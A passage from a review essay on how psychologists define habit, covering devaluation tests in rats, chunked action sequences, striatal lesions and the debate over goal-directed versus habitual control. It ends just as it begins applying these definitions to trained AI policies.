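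The drop in the number of sequences fits the theory, because the pellet came at the end. It is harder to reconcile with the view that a chunked sequence and an outcome-insensitive action are the same thing. Gera and colleagues' finding that people with more fluent movements were less habitual after devaluation raises a similar difficulty for that view.

### A month of practice on a phone

Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, gave people far more practice than most laboratory experiments allow. For a month, 32 patients with the disorder and 33 healthy people used a phone app resembling a small piano to learn two sequences of six moves. Some moves required pressing two or three keys together. The minimum was about 1,200 correct performances of each sequence.

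At first, the patients played more slowly and less regularly than the healthy people, and they took longer to reach a steady rhythm. By the end, both groups took a little under two seconds to play a sequence, and their timing varied very little between performances. The patients became automatic later than the healthy people, although the researchers had expected them to do so sooner because one theory attributes compulsions to an excessive tendency to form habits.

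Banca and colleagues then offered people a choice between two treasure chests, each opened by a different sequence. When the chest for their preferred practised sequence paid less, both groups learned to choose the other. When both chests paid about the same but one needed only three moves of any kind, patients chose the longer, practised sequence more often than healthy people did (p = 0.04).

This could be a sign of habit, but the groups had not differed in an earlier test in which they chose between the same kinds of sequence without pay. The two chests also paid variable amounts in the same range, so people could not easily tell which was better, and patients may find this uncertainty harder. Banca and colleagues suggest that the practised sequence had acquired a value of its own, perhaps because playing it relieved anxiety. If so, a patient who keeps playing it is pursuing a goal that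 the experimenter did not devalue.

The researchers did not run a standard devaluation test because they feared it would disrupt the later tests, so they decline to say firmly that the sequences were habits and not goal-directed skills. Under the chunk definition, the sequences would readily count as habits, since they were fast, regular and practised as units. People gave them up for better pay, but that would show only that they chose between whole sequences with a goal in mind, as the theory predicts.

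### Abilities, single responses and habits

Defining habit as a chunked sequence of actions includes routines that most people would not call habits. A dancer who has rehearsed a routine for one performance can run through it as a unit, but she has no tendency to perform it when she hears music in a shop. Chunking explains how someone can do several things without planning each one, but a habit usually also involves a tendency to do them. Dezfouli and Balleine attribute that tendency largely to the goal-directed system, which determines when a sequence starts. In later work, they develop this into a wider account of how actions and habits work together.

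The definition can also exclude too much. In Hardwick's experiment, the habit that appeared when people had to hurry was a single key press in response to a picture, which was not part of any obvious sequence. Counting the smaller movements of the hand and finger as a sequence would make almost every action a sequence, and the definition would then exclude almost nothing.

Everyday actions are easier to redescribe as parts of longer sequences. During a power cut, someone walks into a dark room and presses the light switch. The light seems to come at the end of this action, so a person who knows about the power cut should not press the switch. Dezfouli and Balleine could reply that the press belongs to a longer sequence, such as opening the door, pressing the switch and putting down a bag. The light is then an intermediate outcome, and its absence does not affect the planner's choice.

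In their model, an animal can start a sequence only in the situation where it learned that sequence, so this reply can be tested. The model predicts that someone already sitting in the room when the power fails will not reach for the switch. If the dark room alone makes them reach for it, a cue-response link explains the habit better than a sequence does.

A more controlled experiment could put one outcome inside a sequence and another at its end. Rats might press a lever for sugar solution and then pull a chain for a pellet, always in that order, with a pause before the next round. After long training, the experimenter would devalue the sugar for some rats and the pellets for others. If the rats have joined the two actions into a unit, they should start fewer rounds when they no longer want the pellets, but not when they no longer want the sugar. If they rely on S-R links or stored values,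 neither devaluation should affect their behavior.

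## Whether the division into two systems holds

The outcome criterion sorts learned actions into two classes. This division makes most sense if two processes compete to control what an animal does, because the animal's response to devaluation then shows which process is in control. But the two may cooperate in every action, or goals may drive most of what looks like habit. In either case, continued pressing for unwanted food would not show that a habit process had taken control.

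### Damage to two parts of the striatum

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which usually make pressing insensitive to devaluation. Some rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, and the others had surgery without the damage. After acquiring an aversion to sucrose, rats in both groups ate less of it, by about the same amount. In the extinction test, averse rats without damage kept pressing, but averse rats with damage pressed less.

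A second experiment added rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the middle of the brain. These rats kept pressing after devaluation, as undamaged rats did, so the effect depends on which part of the striatum is damaged. The experiment could hardly show whether dorsomedial damage causes insensitivity, because the undamaged rats were already insensitive. Watson and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Yin's group for the finding that it does. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, damage to the prelimbic cortex or the mediodorsal thalamus, two regions connected with the dorsomedial striatum, also makes rats less sensitive to an outcome's value and to whether it depends on their actions.

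Damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes rats more sensitive to outcomes, which confusion can't easily explain. The result suggests that the undamaged rats knew what the lever produced, and that something in this region kept that knowledge from affecting their pressing.

The dorsomedial result is weaker evidence for habit because, as Balleine and Dezfouli point out, a rat with such damage may be acting on a faulty goal-directed process rather than on habit. They see better evidence of competition in tests where the lever delivers the devalued food again. Overtrained rats usually soon press more slowly, but rats with damage to the goal-directed network keep pressing for longer, even for food they refuse to eat. Goal-directed control may therefore normally suppress the habit.

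Recordings from undamaged rats support the division less clearly than the lesion results do. *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* found that rats were insensitive to devaluation on average but varied individually. Early in training, activity in the two regions differed somewhat between sensitive and insensitive rats, but the researchers concluded that individual sensitivity did not substantially follow activity in either region. This doesn't overturn the lesion results, because a single rat's devaluation score is a rough measure, but it does mean that nobody can yet tell from activity in these regions whether a particular rat is acting from habit.

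Wood and colleagues cite a comparable division in people. Parkinson's disease, which affects the striatum, impairs the gradual learning of practised responses but leaves people able to learn the same tasks through flexible, conscious knowledge. Amnesia has the opposite effect. These patients show that people have at least two kinds of memory, but it would take a devaluation test to show that one kind ignores the value of outcomes.

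### The same press in two places

Gremel and Costa (2013) found that the same mouse can be goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another (summarised by Watson and colleagues). Their mice pressed the same lever for the same food in both settings, on a ratio schedule in one and an interval schedule in the other.

*Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* used the same method. Undamaged mice pressed less after devaluation in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting, although the difference between settings was only just significant (p = 0.05). Mice with damage to the premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movements, did not press significantly less in either setting. Both groups ate about the same amount before the test, so a difference in fullness is unlikely to explain this result.

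The criterion therefore applies only to what a mouse does in a particular setting, not to a movement or a mouse in general. Defenders of two systems can accept this with little change to their view, by saying that the setting determines which system is in control.

Intermediate results are also compatible with two systems. Suppose a rat presses a lever 10 times a minute for food it wants. After devaluation, it might press 10 times a minute for half the test and stop for the other half, or press 5 times a minute throughout. Either way, it averages 5 presses a minute. Watson and colleagues suggest that animals may switch rapidly between habitual and goal-directed responses, so the total looks graded even though each response is one or the other.

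Balleine and Dezfouli describe an experiment by Halbout and colleagues (2019) that looked at individual presses. Devaluation reduced pressing overall, but it had less effect on presses that the rats followed immediately with a visit to the food tray. Averages can therefore hide differences between presses, though these rats may have been choosing between a chunked sequence and a single action, with no second system involved.

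### A cue for the whole relation

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla proposed that a cue (S) can call up the relation between a response (R) and an outcome (O). Psychologists write this as S:(R-O), where the brackets show that the cue is linked to the relation and not just to the response or the outcome.

The following arrangement shows what this adds to links between pairs of events.

| Cue | Pressing the lever earns | Pulling the chain earns |
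|---|---|---|
| Light | Pellets | Sugar solution |
| Noise | Sugar solution | Pellets |

Each cue occurs with both responses and both foods, and each response has earned both foods, so a rat that had learned only these pairs could not work out which response earns pellets in the light. If the experimenter then makes pellets disgusting, and the rat presses less in the light and pulls less in the noise, it must have learned what each response earns during each cue.

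A rat like this would be both controlled by cues and goal-directed. Turner and Balleine suggested that their unreliable signal had worked in this way. Similarly, for the mice that pressed in two settings, each setting may have signalled what pressing achieved there, as well as determining which system was in control.

The hierarchical account does not explain why overtrained rats ignore devaluation. A rat that has learned how the cue, the press and the food are related should press less when it stops wanting the food. The account therefore does not eliminate the category of outcome-insensitive actions, but it does undermine the assumption that an action controlled by a cue cannot also draw on knowledge of its outcome.

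### Actions that a free pellet brings back

Balleine and Dezfouli argue that ordinary goal-directed actions begin with something like a habit. Their evidence comes from experiments by Ostlund and Balleine (2007) on reinstatement, in which an action returns after extinction.

Rats learned two actions that earned different foods. The experimenters then withheld both foods until the rats gave up both actions. When the experimenters delivered one of the foods for free, the rats resumed the action that had earned it.

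The free food might have reminded the rats of something they could work for. It might also have acted as a cue, because during ordinary training a rat often eats a pellet and then presses again, so a pellet comes before a press as well as after it. To separate these explanations, the experimenters trained other rats to alternate between two actions. In a simplified version, a rat pressed a lever for a pellet, then pulled a chain for sugar, then pressed for a pellet again. After extinction, it received a free pellet.

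The rat should press if the pellet reminded it of a goal, because pressing had earned pellets, and pull the chain if the pellet was a cue for the next action. The rats performed the action that had followed the food. Making the free food undesirable did not weaken this effect, so the effect did not depend on the rats wanting the food.

The experimenters then tested whether the value of the food earned by the prompted action mattered. In the example, this meant devaluing the sugar. The pellet still prompted the rat to choose the chain, but the rat pulled it less vigorously. Choosing the action and performing it therefore depended on different things.

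Balleine and Dezfouli explain this with a model that has its origins in an idea of Thorndike's:

1. A stimulus produces an urge to act, which is too weak by itself to cause the action.
2. The urge brings the action to mind, and the action brings its outcome to mind.
3. The animal evaluates the outcome by its present needs.
4. A good outcome strengthens the urge enough for the animal to act, while a bad one blocks it.

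The model answers an old objection to Tolman's theory. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie complained that a rat guided only by knowledge would remain buried in thought, because nothing would make it act. In this model, the stimulus provides the impulse to act, and the rat only has to allow or suppress it. The model also doesn't need an arbiter to choose between two rival systems.

The reinstatement results support the separation of choosing from evaluating, but other models can explain them. A pellet might remind the rat that pulling now earns sugar, which the hierarchical account would allow. The rats had also learned two actions for two foods, which usually keeps rats sensitive to devaluation. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how rats begin goal-directed actions, but they don't show that an overtrained rat evaluates anything before it presses.

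### Can cooperation explain the lesions?

Opposite effects of damage do not prove that two systems compete. Removing a car's brakes and weakening its engine have opposite effects on its speed, but a driver uses both the brakes and the engine to control it. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that dorsolateral damage may simply slow the rat down. Without the damage, an overtrained rat might press before it had evaluated the outcome.

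A simple calculation shows how much of the rest their model can explain. Suppose a rat presses when its urge to press and its evaluation of the food add up to more than 1. The evaluation is 0.3 for food the rat wants and -0.3 for food it doesn't want. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that training strengthens the urge and dorsolateral damage weakens it.

| Rat | Urge | Total for wanted food | Total for unwanted food | What the rat does |
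|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately trained | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Presses only for wanted food |
| Overtrained | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | Presses for either food |
| Overtrained, dorsolateral damage | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Presses only for wanted food |
| Moderately trained, no evaluation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Does not press |

The first three rows match the experiments, but the last does not. If dorsomedial damage removed the evaluation, a moderately trained rat should stop pressing, because its urge is too weak. But rats with this damage keep pressing and ignore devaluation. The model can explain this if the damage leaves a general encouragement to act that no longer depends on the particular food. A theory of two competing systems explains it more directly, because in that theory a habit strong enough to produce the press already exists.

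The calculation also leaves out Balleine and Dezfouli's main explanation of overtraining, which is that pressing becomes part of a chunked sequence and its outcome is no longer evaluated. On their account, a rat could ignore devaluation either because the urge to press is too strong or fast to stop or because the evaluation doesn't include the pellet, and both could produce the same devaluation score.

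### Goals behind apparent habits

In the collaborative model, habit still contributes to every action. Moors, Boddez and De Houwer take a more radical view in *The power of goal-directed processes*, arguing that goals can explain most supposedly habitual behaviour without habit. They accept that stimulus-response links exist, but think these links seldom determine what people do.

Moors and colleagues mainly dispute the assumption that goal-directed processes are slow and demanding, which would mean that a person who is tired or hurried has to fall back on habit. They argue that working out what to do can be easy when there are few options and outcomes to consider, and cite an experiment in which people chose the more profitable options without being able to say which these were. People may also find it easier to process a stimulus that is relevant to a goal. In several studies, images or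 words that people could not consciously see affected them only if they related to a current goal.

If both processes can run quickly and at the same time, Moors and colleagues think the goal-directed process should usually win, because it is more likely to get people what they want. When people act against their own interests, the conflict is usually between goals. A smoker who lights up after deciding to quit may want relief from craving more than better health in 20 years.

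The weakest step in their argument is the claim that the mind always favours the process with better results. This would be useful, but that does not show that it happens. Overtrained rats suggest otherwise, because they keep pressing a lever for food that they know disgusts them.

Moors and colleagues accept that habit can determine behaviour in at least two kinds of case. In the first, a person has a general goal, such as getting to work, but has not decided on details such as each turn. A practised link can then determine the turn because no specific goal opposes it. In the second, a person has too little time or attention for even a simple goal-directed process to finish. Moors and colleagues add that it is hard to tell a habit from a goal-directed process that ran out of time.

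They have a similar doubt about someone who sets out for the shops but drives to work instead, since being in the car might have revived the goal of being at work.

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) make a stronger challenge in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, arguing that habitual behaviour does respond to changes in its outcomes. It may respond more slowly than other behaviour because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. If it persists long after its original goal has gone, it has probably become attached to another goal.

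The idea of reduced attention is hard to apply to the overtrained rat, because the rat has no bad consequences to overlook in an extinction test. Kruglanski and Szumowska could say instead that the rat no longer pays attention to what it expects from pressing, but Dickinson used "habit" to mean an action performed without regard to its expected outcome.

### Habits and goals that respond to different things

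Wood and colleagues reply that some changes affect people with strong habits and others affect people pursuing goals. They argue that if habits were really goals, the same changes should affect both.

One of their examples is a study of students who moved to a new university. Students who could exercise in a similar place, such as an indoor track, kept up their exercise habit whatever their intentions. Those whose place changed kept exercising only if they strongly intended to. The students' intentions had not changed with the place, so a loss of motivation does not explain the difference.

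In another study, tired people who read about the health risks of sugar became more negative about it than people who were not tired. But in a taste test, the tired people with strong habits of drinking sugary drinks kept drinking them, while the others acted on their new attitudes. If a single process turned attitudes into action, tiredness would not have moved people's attitudes against sugar while moving habitual drinkers' behavior toward it.

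Moors and colleagues could count tiredness among the poor conditions under which habits take over. But tiredness is common, so their exception would then cover much of everyday behaviour. They could also propose that the tired drinkers wanted comfort more than health. That would need its own evidence, especially since the drinkers who were not tired had the same habit but followed their attitudes.

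### The disputed reaction times

The most direct disagreement is over the fruit game, in which players changed their responses when De Houwer and colleagues changed which responses earned points. Wood and colleagues obtained the data and analyzed the players' response times, reasoning that a player who had to suppress an old habit would be slower even when answering correctly.

The game includes "incongruent" items meant to encourage habit. For example, when a pear is the cue, pressing left might earn an apple, and when an apple is the cue, pressing right earns a pear. The pear is then linked to the left key as a cue and to the right key as an outcome. Thinking about outcomes therefore causes confusion, so players are expected to rely on a direct link between the cue and the key.

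After the change in points, players were slower on these items than on the others. Wood and colleagues' regression implies a gap of about 200 milliseconds on the first trial, which shrank to almost nothing by the 36th. They concluded that the cues still prompted the old responses, and that players overrode those responses to earn points.

In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer, Buabang and their co-authors called the reanalysis misleading. They said a more detailed analysis of the same data supported goal-directed explanations.

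The response times are weak evidence for either side. Confusion about outcomes could also slow players down, since the pear is linked to both keys. Wood and colleagues analysed only the trials after the change, so their result does not show whether players had been just as slow on incongruent items before it. If they had been, the delay could be explained without supposing that they were overriding a habit.

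The comparison also combined two kinds of item. "Congruent" items use the same fruit as cue and outcome, which makes them especially easy, while "biconditional" items use different fruits without the conflict. Wood and colleagues report in a note that response times for biconditional items fell between those for congruent items and those for items with the conflict. Some of the gap may therefore come from how easy the congruent items were. They also acknowledge that players had practised every kind of item extensively, so responses to the supposedly non-habitual items could have become habits too.

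A better test would give players different amounts of practice on items of the same kind and measure their speed before and after the change. If players slowed down more on the items they had practised more, an old response would be a likely cause. To rule out an old goal as the cause, the experimenter could include two cues for different keys that had earned the same fruit and the same points. Confusion about what a key earns would then not lead the player to press the practised one.

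### What each view does to the criterion

If two systems compete to control an action, the distinction between habitual and goal-directed control can stay. Insensitivity to an outcome is then evidence that the habitual system controlled the action, at least when the experimenter has ruled out confusion and other goals. The distinction applies to what the systems do, so a series of presses can still be partly habitual.

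If the processes cooperate, sensitivity to outcomes becomes a matter of degree. Balleine and Dezfouli discuss a model by Keramati and colleagues (2016) that makes this precise. In this model, an animal plans a certain number of steps ahead and relies on stored values for the rest. Suppose a rat has to press a lever, walk to a tray and eat a pellet that has become disgusting to it. If it plans all three steps, it foresees the disgusting pellet. If it plans only the first, it presses, because it relies on the value it stored for the remaining steps when the pellet was still good. The same rat might still notice that the lever had become painful to touch. Its score on a devaluation test would therefore measure how far ahead it planned relative to how far away the outcome was.

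If Moors and colleagues are right, insensitivity to outcomes could remain the defining criterion of habit, but few human actions would meet it. Psychologists would then have to say that most of the behaviours people call habits are not habits. De Houwer's group avoid this by using "habitual behaviour" for the behaviour they want to explain. They ask how far it depends on stimulus-response links and how far on goals, so whether habits are insensitive to outcomes becomes a question for research.

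*Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, a more recent paper that defends stimulus-response habits, says cautiously that habit activation "does not depend strongly on motivation." This allows that goals may have some influence, and so that the difference may be one of degree. But the two sides still give different practical advice. Moors and colleagues recommend changing what people expect from an action and how much they value it, while the later paper recommends changing the behaviour itself by using rewards and disrupting the cues that trigger it.

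The case for two separable processes is much stronger in rats than in people. An explanation of the rats' behaviour based on goals alone must account for why damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes them stop pressing for food they already dislike. The damage might change how they decide whether an old expectation still applies, or remove some other goal that kept them pressing, but each proposal would need its own test. In people, experimenters have not produced insensitivity as reliably, or shown that interfering with one particular part of the brain removes it.

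## Proposals to keep, demote or replace the criterion

Psychologists who accept that the outcome criterion works better in rats than in people still have to decide what to do about the definition. De Houwer traces many of their difficulties to the causes that they build into it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Everyday definitions mostly describe behaviour, but scientific definitions of habit also mention causes. They may require that repetition produced the behaviour, that an S-R association triggers it, or that no goal guides it.
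2. Nobody can observe a cause directly. Researchers have to infer it, which is harder still when the cause is something in the mind.
3. A definition that includes causes therefore makes it difficult to establish whether a particular behaviour is a habit.
4. Such a definition also mixes up what researchers want to explain with their explanation of it. If they have the cause wrong, they may learn little about the behaviour they set out to study, and they are less likely to consider other causes.
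5. Researchers can therefore avoid many of these problems by putting fewer causes into the definition.

S-R associations add nothing to the definition of habit if calling a behaviour an S-R habit only means that a stimulus triggers it without any goal. If the term means something more specific, such as a link that rewards strengthen gradually, researchers need a further test to tell habits from other behaviour that a stimulus triggers. De Houwer strongly recommends leaving S-R associations out of the definition.

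Watson and colleagues take this as advice to stop discussing S-R associations, but De Houwer would keep them as one possible explanation of habits. Watson and colleagues also reply that slips like the weekend driver's plainly go against people's goals, so a system other than the goal-directed one must produce them. De Houwer could agree that such a slip is a habit and still ask whether an S-R association or a memory of earlier drives caused it.

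De Houwer is more permissive about whether a habit has to be "stimulus-driven". To call behaviour stimulus-driven is to make two causal claims, that a stimulus prompts it and that no goal is involved, and the second is much harder to establish. He still thinks psychologists have good reason to care about goals, because changing a person's goals only affects behaviour that depends on them. Researchers interested in goals can keep defining habits as stimulus-driven if they are cautious about their tests. Those who want to know why people act quickly, or feel they have little control, can define habits as automatic behaviour instead. He advises them to choose features they can verify, such as how soon a behaviour starts in a given context.

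### Whether a description is enough

Including a cause in a definition can improve it when the cause can be tested for. Physicians once identified consumption by symptoms such as coughing and wasting, but they now define tuberculosis by the bacterium that causes it, which they can test for. De Houwer accepts that including a cause does less harm when the assumption about the cause turns out to be right. Psychologists have no comparable test for an S-R association, so his advice to leave such associations out of the definition of habit is sound for now.

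A purely descriptive definition of habit, such as any behaviour that starts quickly and feels uncontrolled, would include flinching at a loud bang. To exclude flinching, psychologists would have to add that a person acquires a habit through repetition, which is a claim about causes. De Houwer admits that showing the effect of repetition takes careful experiments, because an action someone has performed often is usually one they have also performed recently.

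A descriptive definition of habit could also leave out much of what made the concept interesting. Suppose a therapist tells a patient that his hand-washing is a habit. If the therapist means only that he washes quickly and feels unable to stop, the patient already knows this. It would be more useful to learn that he would keep washing even if he stopped fearing germs, because that bears on which treatments might help.

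Defenders of a descriptive definition can answer that researchers could still test whether such behaviour persists without its goal, and might even do so more honestly. In a reply to a reviewer, Banca and colleagues cite Kruglanski and Szumowska's objection to definitions that make independence from goals a basic attribute of habits. If habits are independent of goals by definition, no experiment can test whether they are.

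"Outcome insensitivity" can describe a test result, such as a rat pressing at about the same rate after devaluation, without making the causal claim that no goal guides the pressing. Watson and colleagues suggest clearer labels for different kinds of habit, including "devaluation-insensitive habits", which a researcher could use for the test result while leaving the cause open. The label might also apply to a confused rat, but that would do little harm if nobody took the label as an explanation.

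### Keeping the definition and improving the tests

*Habit and persistence* (2024) describes the devaluation test as perhaps the clearest way to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, and many animal researchers agree. On this view, psychologists should keep the definition and run better experiments.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues want experimenters to check devaluation in each participant and to use a method that devalues only one outcome. Eating crisps until full can make chocolate less appealing too, which narrows the gap in appeal between the two foods and makes people look more habitual than they are.

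Watson and colleagues would also change the training. People and animals are slower to learn which outcome each response produces when several responses produce the same one. S-R associations may therefore be more likely to control behavior in tasks with shared outcomes, and they think this could explain why extra practice had an effect in Hardwick's experiment but not in many others. They also recommend changing as little as possible between training and test, since telling people that a new phase is starting may be enough to make them think about their goals again.

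Simpler training may also help make people insensitive. Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*, studied chains in which one response leads to a second. They extinguished the second response and measured whether people still made the first. People made it less often, however long they had trained, until a later experiment in which each person learned only one chain. In that experiment, extended training did make the first response insensitive. This resembles the finding that rats become insensitive more readily with one lever than with two. But the test changed what the first response led to, so it doesn't show that people would also ignore a drop in a reward's value.

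Better statistics would require large groups of animals. Watson and colleagues suggest that researchers could agree on a threshold for declaring a habit. Suppose they agreed that devaluation must reduce pressing by less than 10%. If rats press about 10 times a minute and typically differ from their group's average by 5, an experimenter would need about 190 rats in each group to exclude a larger drop with 95% confidence, even if the devalued and non-devalued groups had identical averages. With a threshold of 30%, about 22 rats in each group would be enough, but rats that had cut their pressing by a quarter could count as insensitive. Testing each rat in both conditions would reduce these numbers.

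Even a perfect version of the test would apply to few everyday habits. Watson and colleagues point out that experimenters often cannot devalue the outcome of an action such as going straight to the gym after work or brushing one's teeth before bed. The laboratory test also requires actions that continue for a while without reward. An action that was rewarded every time in training may stop too soon to measure, so experimenters usually reward only some responses.

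### Adding positive marks

Balleine and Dezfouli keep insensitivity but no longer think it is enough. They call the usual definition "simply too broad", because an animal with a faulty goal-directed process can fail the same tests. On their definition, a habit has four marks:

- The animal starts and completes it relatively quickly.
- The movement is much the same each time.
- It belongs to a chunked sequence of actions.
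- It is insensitive to its own consequences, both to their value and to whether they depend on the action.

The marks are all supposed to result from chunking, which makes actions faster because the animal does not stop to evaluate each one. Repeating the movement at the same point in the sequence also makes it more uniform. The first three marks help rule out confusion, since a rat that is trying things out is unlikely to press faster and more uniformly than before.

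But requiring all four marks would exclude a lot, including the single key presses in Hardwick's experiment. Adams's classic result would no longer be enough to establish a habit, because he counted his rats' presses and the counts don't show whether each press was quick or uniform. It is also doubtful that the marks reliably occur together, since Gera and colleagues found that people with more fluent movements were less habitual after devaluation.

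Watson and colleagues agree that devaluation tests can only show whether behaviour is goal-directed and that identifying a habit takes further evidence, but they don't insist on a fixed list of what that evidence must include. They describe a maze experiment by Smith and Graybiel (2013) that combined a devaluation test with other evidence. A tone signalled which arm of the maze held food. After the experimenters made one food disgusting, rats with less training tended to turn the other way when the tone signalled that food, while rats with extended training kept running towards it. The habitual runs were also faster, and the rats turned their heads less at the junction, as if they were no longer deliberating.

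Positive signs of habit need as much scrutiny as negative ones. In an experiment by van Elzelingen and colleagues (2022), rats pressed a "seeking" lever to gain access to a "taking" lever, which earned them a food pellet when pressed. Once a week, the experimenters offered both levers together. At first, the rats mostly chose the taking lever, but over ten weeks they increasingly chose the seeking lever, which had never produced food directly. The experimenters saw this as a positive sign of habit. Watson and colleagues object that the rats may have been acting strategically, because pressing the seeking lever had always been the first step. The rats also checked the food tray more often after pressing the taking lever, which suggests that they still knew which lever produced the pellet.

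Keeping insensitivity as a necessary condition could also rule out some habits. Ceceli and colleagues (2020) asked people to press a key for some colours and hold back for others. People found it harder to hold back for green than for red, presumably because of their lifelong experience with traffic lights. This difference disappeared when they received feedback and rewards for correct responses. If a habit must be insensitive to outcomes under all conditions, the tendency to respond to green was not a habit, but it looks more like a habit that people managed to control.

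A single positive sign, such as a cue's control over one specific response, would be easier to apply than a list of four.

### A cluster of features

Researchers could also drop the idea that any one feature is essential. Handel and Smith (2024), in *Making and breaking habits*, find that researchers conceive of habit differently in animal and human studies, which makes it hard to apply results from one to the other. They discuss automaticity as another way to assess habits. They also review evidence that the habitual and goal-directed systems learn in parallel, sometimes competing and sometimes cooperating. If both systems contribute to an action, a single test is unlikely to be enough to classify it.

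Applied researchers combine features from different traditions. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, a 2026 trial, describes habits as learned links between cues and behaviour, with the features of automaticity. It also mentions outcome insensitivity as a defining feature in laboratory research, but considers a strict division between habitual and goal-directed behaviour less likely in people. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a review of experiments on alcohol, likewise treats both kinds of control as parts of one decision process, which can become strongly biased towards automatic responding. Wood and colleagues use two features of habit memory, the rapid activation of a specific response and resistance to change, to explain when people act on habit.

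A cluster definition needs a rule for how many features make an action a habit. If any two of Balleine and Dezfouli's four features were enough, two habits could share none of them, since one could be fast and chunked and the other uniform and insensitive to outcomes. If three were required, any two habits would share at least two features.

Physicians use rules like this for syndromes whose symptoms tend to occur together, which suggests a common cause. Habit is a weaker candidate for such a rule, because laboratory measures of it have often been unrelated to one another. A cluster definition might still be convenient for describing how practice changes behaviour, but inferring a habit's other features from one of them would be risky.

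### Splitting the term

Schreiner, Renteria and Gremel (2020) argue in *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* that researchers should claim only what their test can show. An action that persists after devaluation is insensitive to value, and one that persists after contingency degradation is insensitive to contingency. Calling either action habitual suggests that it is insensitive to both.

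Brain damage can impair sensitivity to an outcome's value and sensitivity to contingency separately. Rats with damage to the insular cortex, which helps to process taste, lose their sensitivity to devaluation but still respond to contingency degradation. Other regions, including the dorsal hippocampus, seem necessary for sensitivity to contingency but not to value. In an experiment on rats without brain damage, devaluing the food did not change how they responded to an omission schedule, so rats can apparently learn that an action prevents food from being delivered whether or not they want the food.

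Even two methods of devaluation may depend on different processes. When one laboratory removed dopamine from rats' prelimbic cortex, the rats became less sensitive to contingency but still responded to devaluation by illness. Another laboratory used a similar procedure but devalued the food by letting the rats eat their fill, and these rats became insensitive to both contingency and devaluation. Schreiner and colleagues suggest that dopamine in this region helps rats respond to changes in their hunger but does not help them use what they have learned from being ill. That is a reasonable guess, although the laboratories may have differed in other ways.

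The distinction is especially useful for addiction. A person dependent on a drug may quickly find a new supplier when the old one disappears, yet keep taking the drug despite the harm it does. Neither "goal-directed" nor "habitual" describes both behaviours. In one experiment, cocaine made rats less sensitive to the devaluation of food. In another, it did not change their sensitivity to devaluation but made them more sensitive to contingency degradation. Schreiner and colleagues conclude that cocaine sometimes makes animals both more goal-directed and more habitual, but neither experiment showed both effects in the same animals.

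The drawback is a much longer list of categories. Two tests with two possible results give four kinds of action. Four tests (satiety, illness, degradation and omission) would give sixteen, and few researchers would have the resources to run them all. Schreiner and colleagues also admit that the broader terms still have some merit, because longer training and interval schedules tend to reduce sensitivity to both value and contingency. One compromise would be the stricter definition of habit, under which an action must fail both a test of value and a test of contingency, as the actions of Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice did.

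The term could also be split by field. Besides "devaluation-insensitive habits", Watson and colleagues propose "procedural habits" for fluent, practised sequences. Gardner and colleagues say there is no correct definition of habit, and the most useful ones are clear, practical and consistent with theory and evidence. Under their own definition, a habit can make behaviour persist after its goal has lost its value, but doesn't have to.

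Separate labels for the two kinds of habit would prevent some misunderstandings but could hide a real connection between them. Turner and colleagues (2022) trained rats to poke their noses into five holes in sequence. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum started fewer sequences and completed them more slowly than rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum. The dorsolateral striatum therefore seems to matter both for fluent sequences and for insensitivity to devaluation. It may serve one function that both require, or two different functions, and researchers would not find out which if they never compared the two kinds of habit.

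### Four cases

The table applies the four main definitions to an overtrained rat, the concert pianist who stays at home when her concert is cancelled, the woman who turns towards her office at the weekend, and a man who is full but keeps eating because his companion is still eating.

| Case | Outcome insensitivity | Cue-triggered response | Automaticity | Chunked sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
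| Overtrained rat | Habit | Habit if the lever directly evokes pressing | Unclear from the number of presses | Habit if pressing has joined a longer sequence |
| Fluent pianist | Not a habit | Not a habit | Her finger movements are habits | Her practised passages are habits |
| Weekend driver | Habit | Habit if the junction prompted the turn | Habit | Habit if the turn followed from earlier steps |
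| Full diner | Habit if only the food matters | Habit if repetition has linked the two | Habit if practice has made it unthinking | Not a habit, apart from practised movements |

The pianist's playing counts as habitual only under definitions of habit that concern how she plays. Cancelling the concert could stop her from playing, but she would have to practise to change her fingering.

The diner is the hardest case for the outcome criterion. He keeps eating after food has lost its value to him, just as the rat keeps pressing, but he may be eating to be polite. If so, the experimenter has devalued the wrong outcome. Sending his companion away would not show whether he eats out of habit or politeness, because it would remove both his reason to be polite and a possible cue for the habit.

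In a better test, the companion would stay at the table, still eating, and tell him that she would be happier if he stopped. If he is eating out of politeness, he should stop. If he carries on, politeness is unlikely to be the reason, but he may be copying her, as he might copy a stranger. To show that he has a habit, the experimenter would also need evidence that practice had produced it. For example, he might be more likely to keep eating with someone he has shared hundreds of meals with than with an equally close friend he has rarely eaten with.

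## What each definition says about trained AI policies

Researchers who train an AI policy, the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does, can record every reward it receives. They can also copy it, freeze it and measure the activity inside it, whereas nobody can replay the diner's past meals or read his reasons for eating from his brain. Applying the definitions of habit to experiments on AI policies still takes some interpretation, because psychologists developed the definitions for animals that get hungry and fall ill, and the AI researchers who ran the most relevant experiments were mostly not asking about habit.

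### Two changes and three learners

A small invented example shows why it is too simple to equate model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with goal-directed action.

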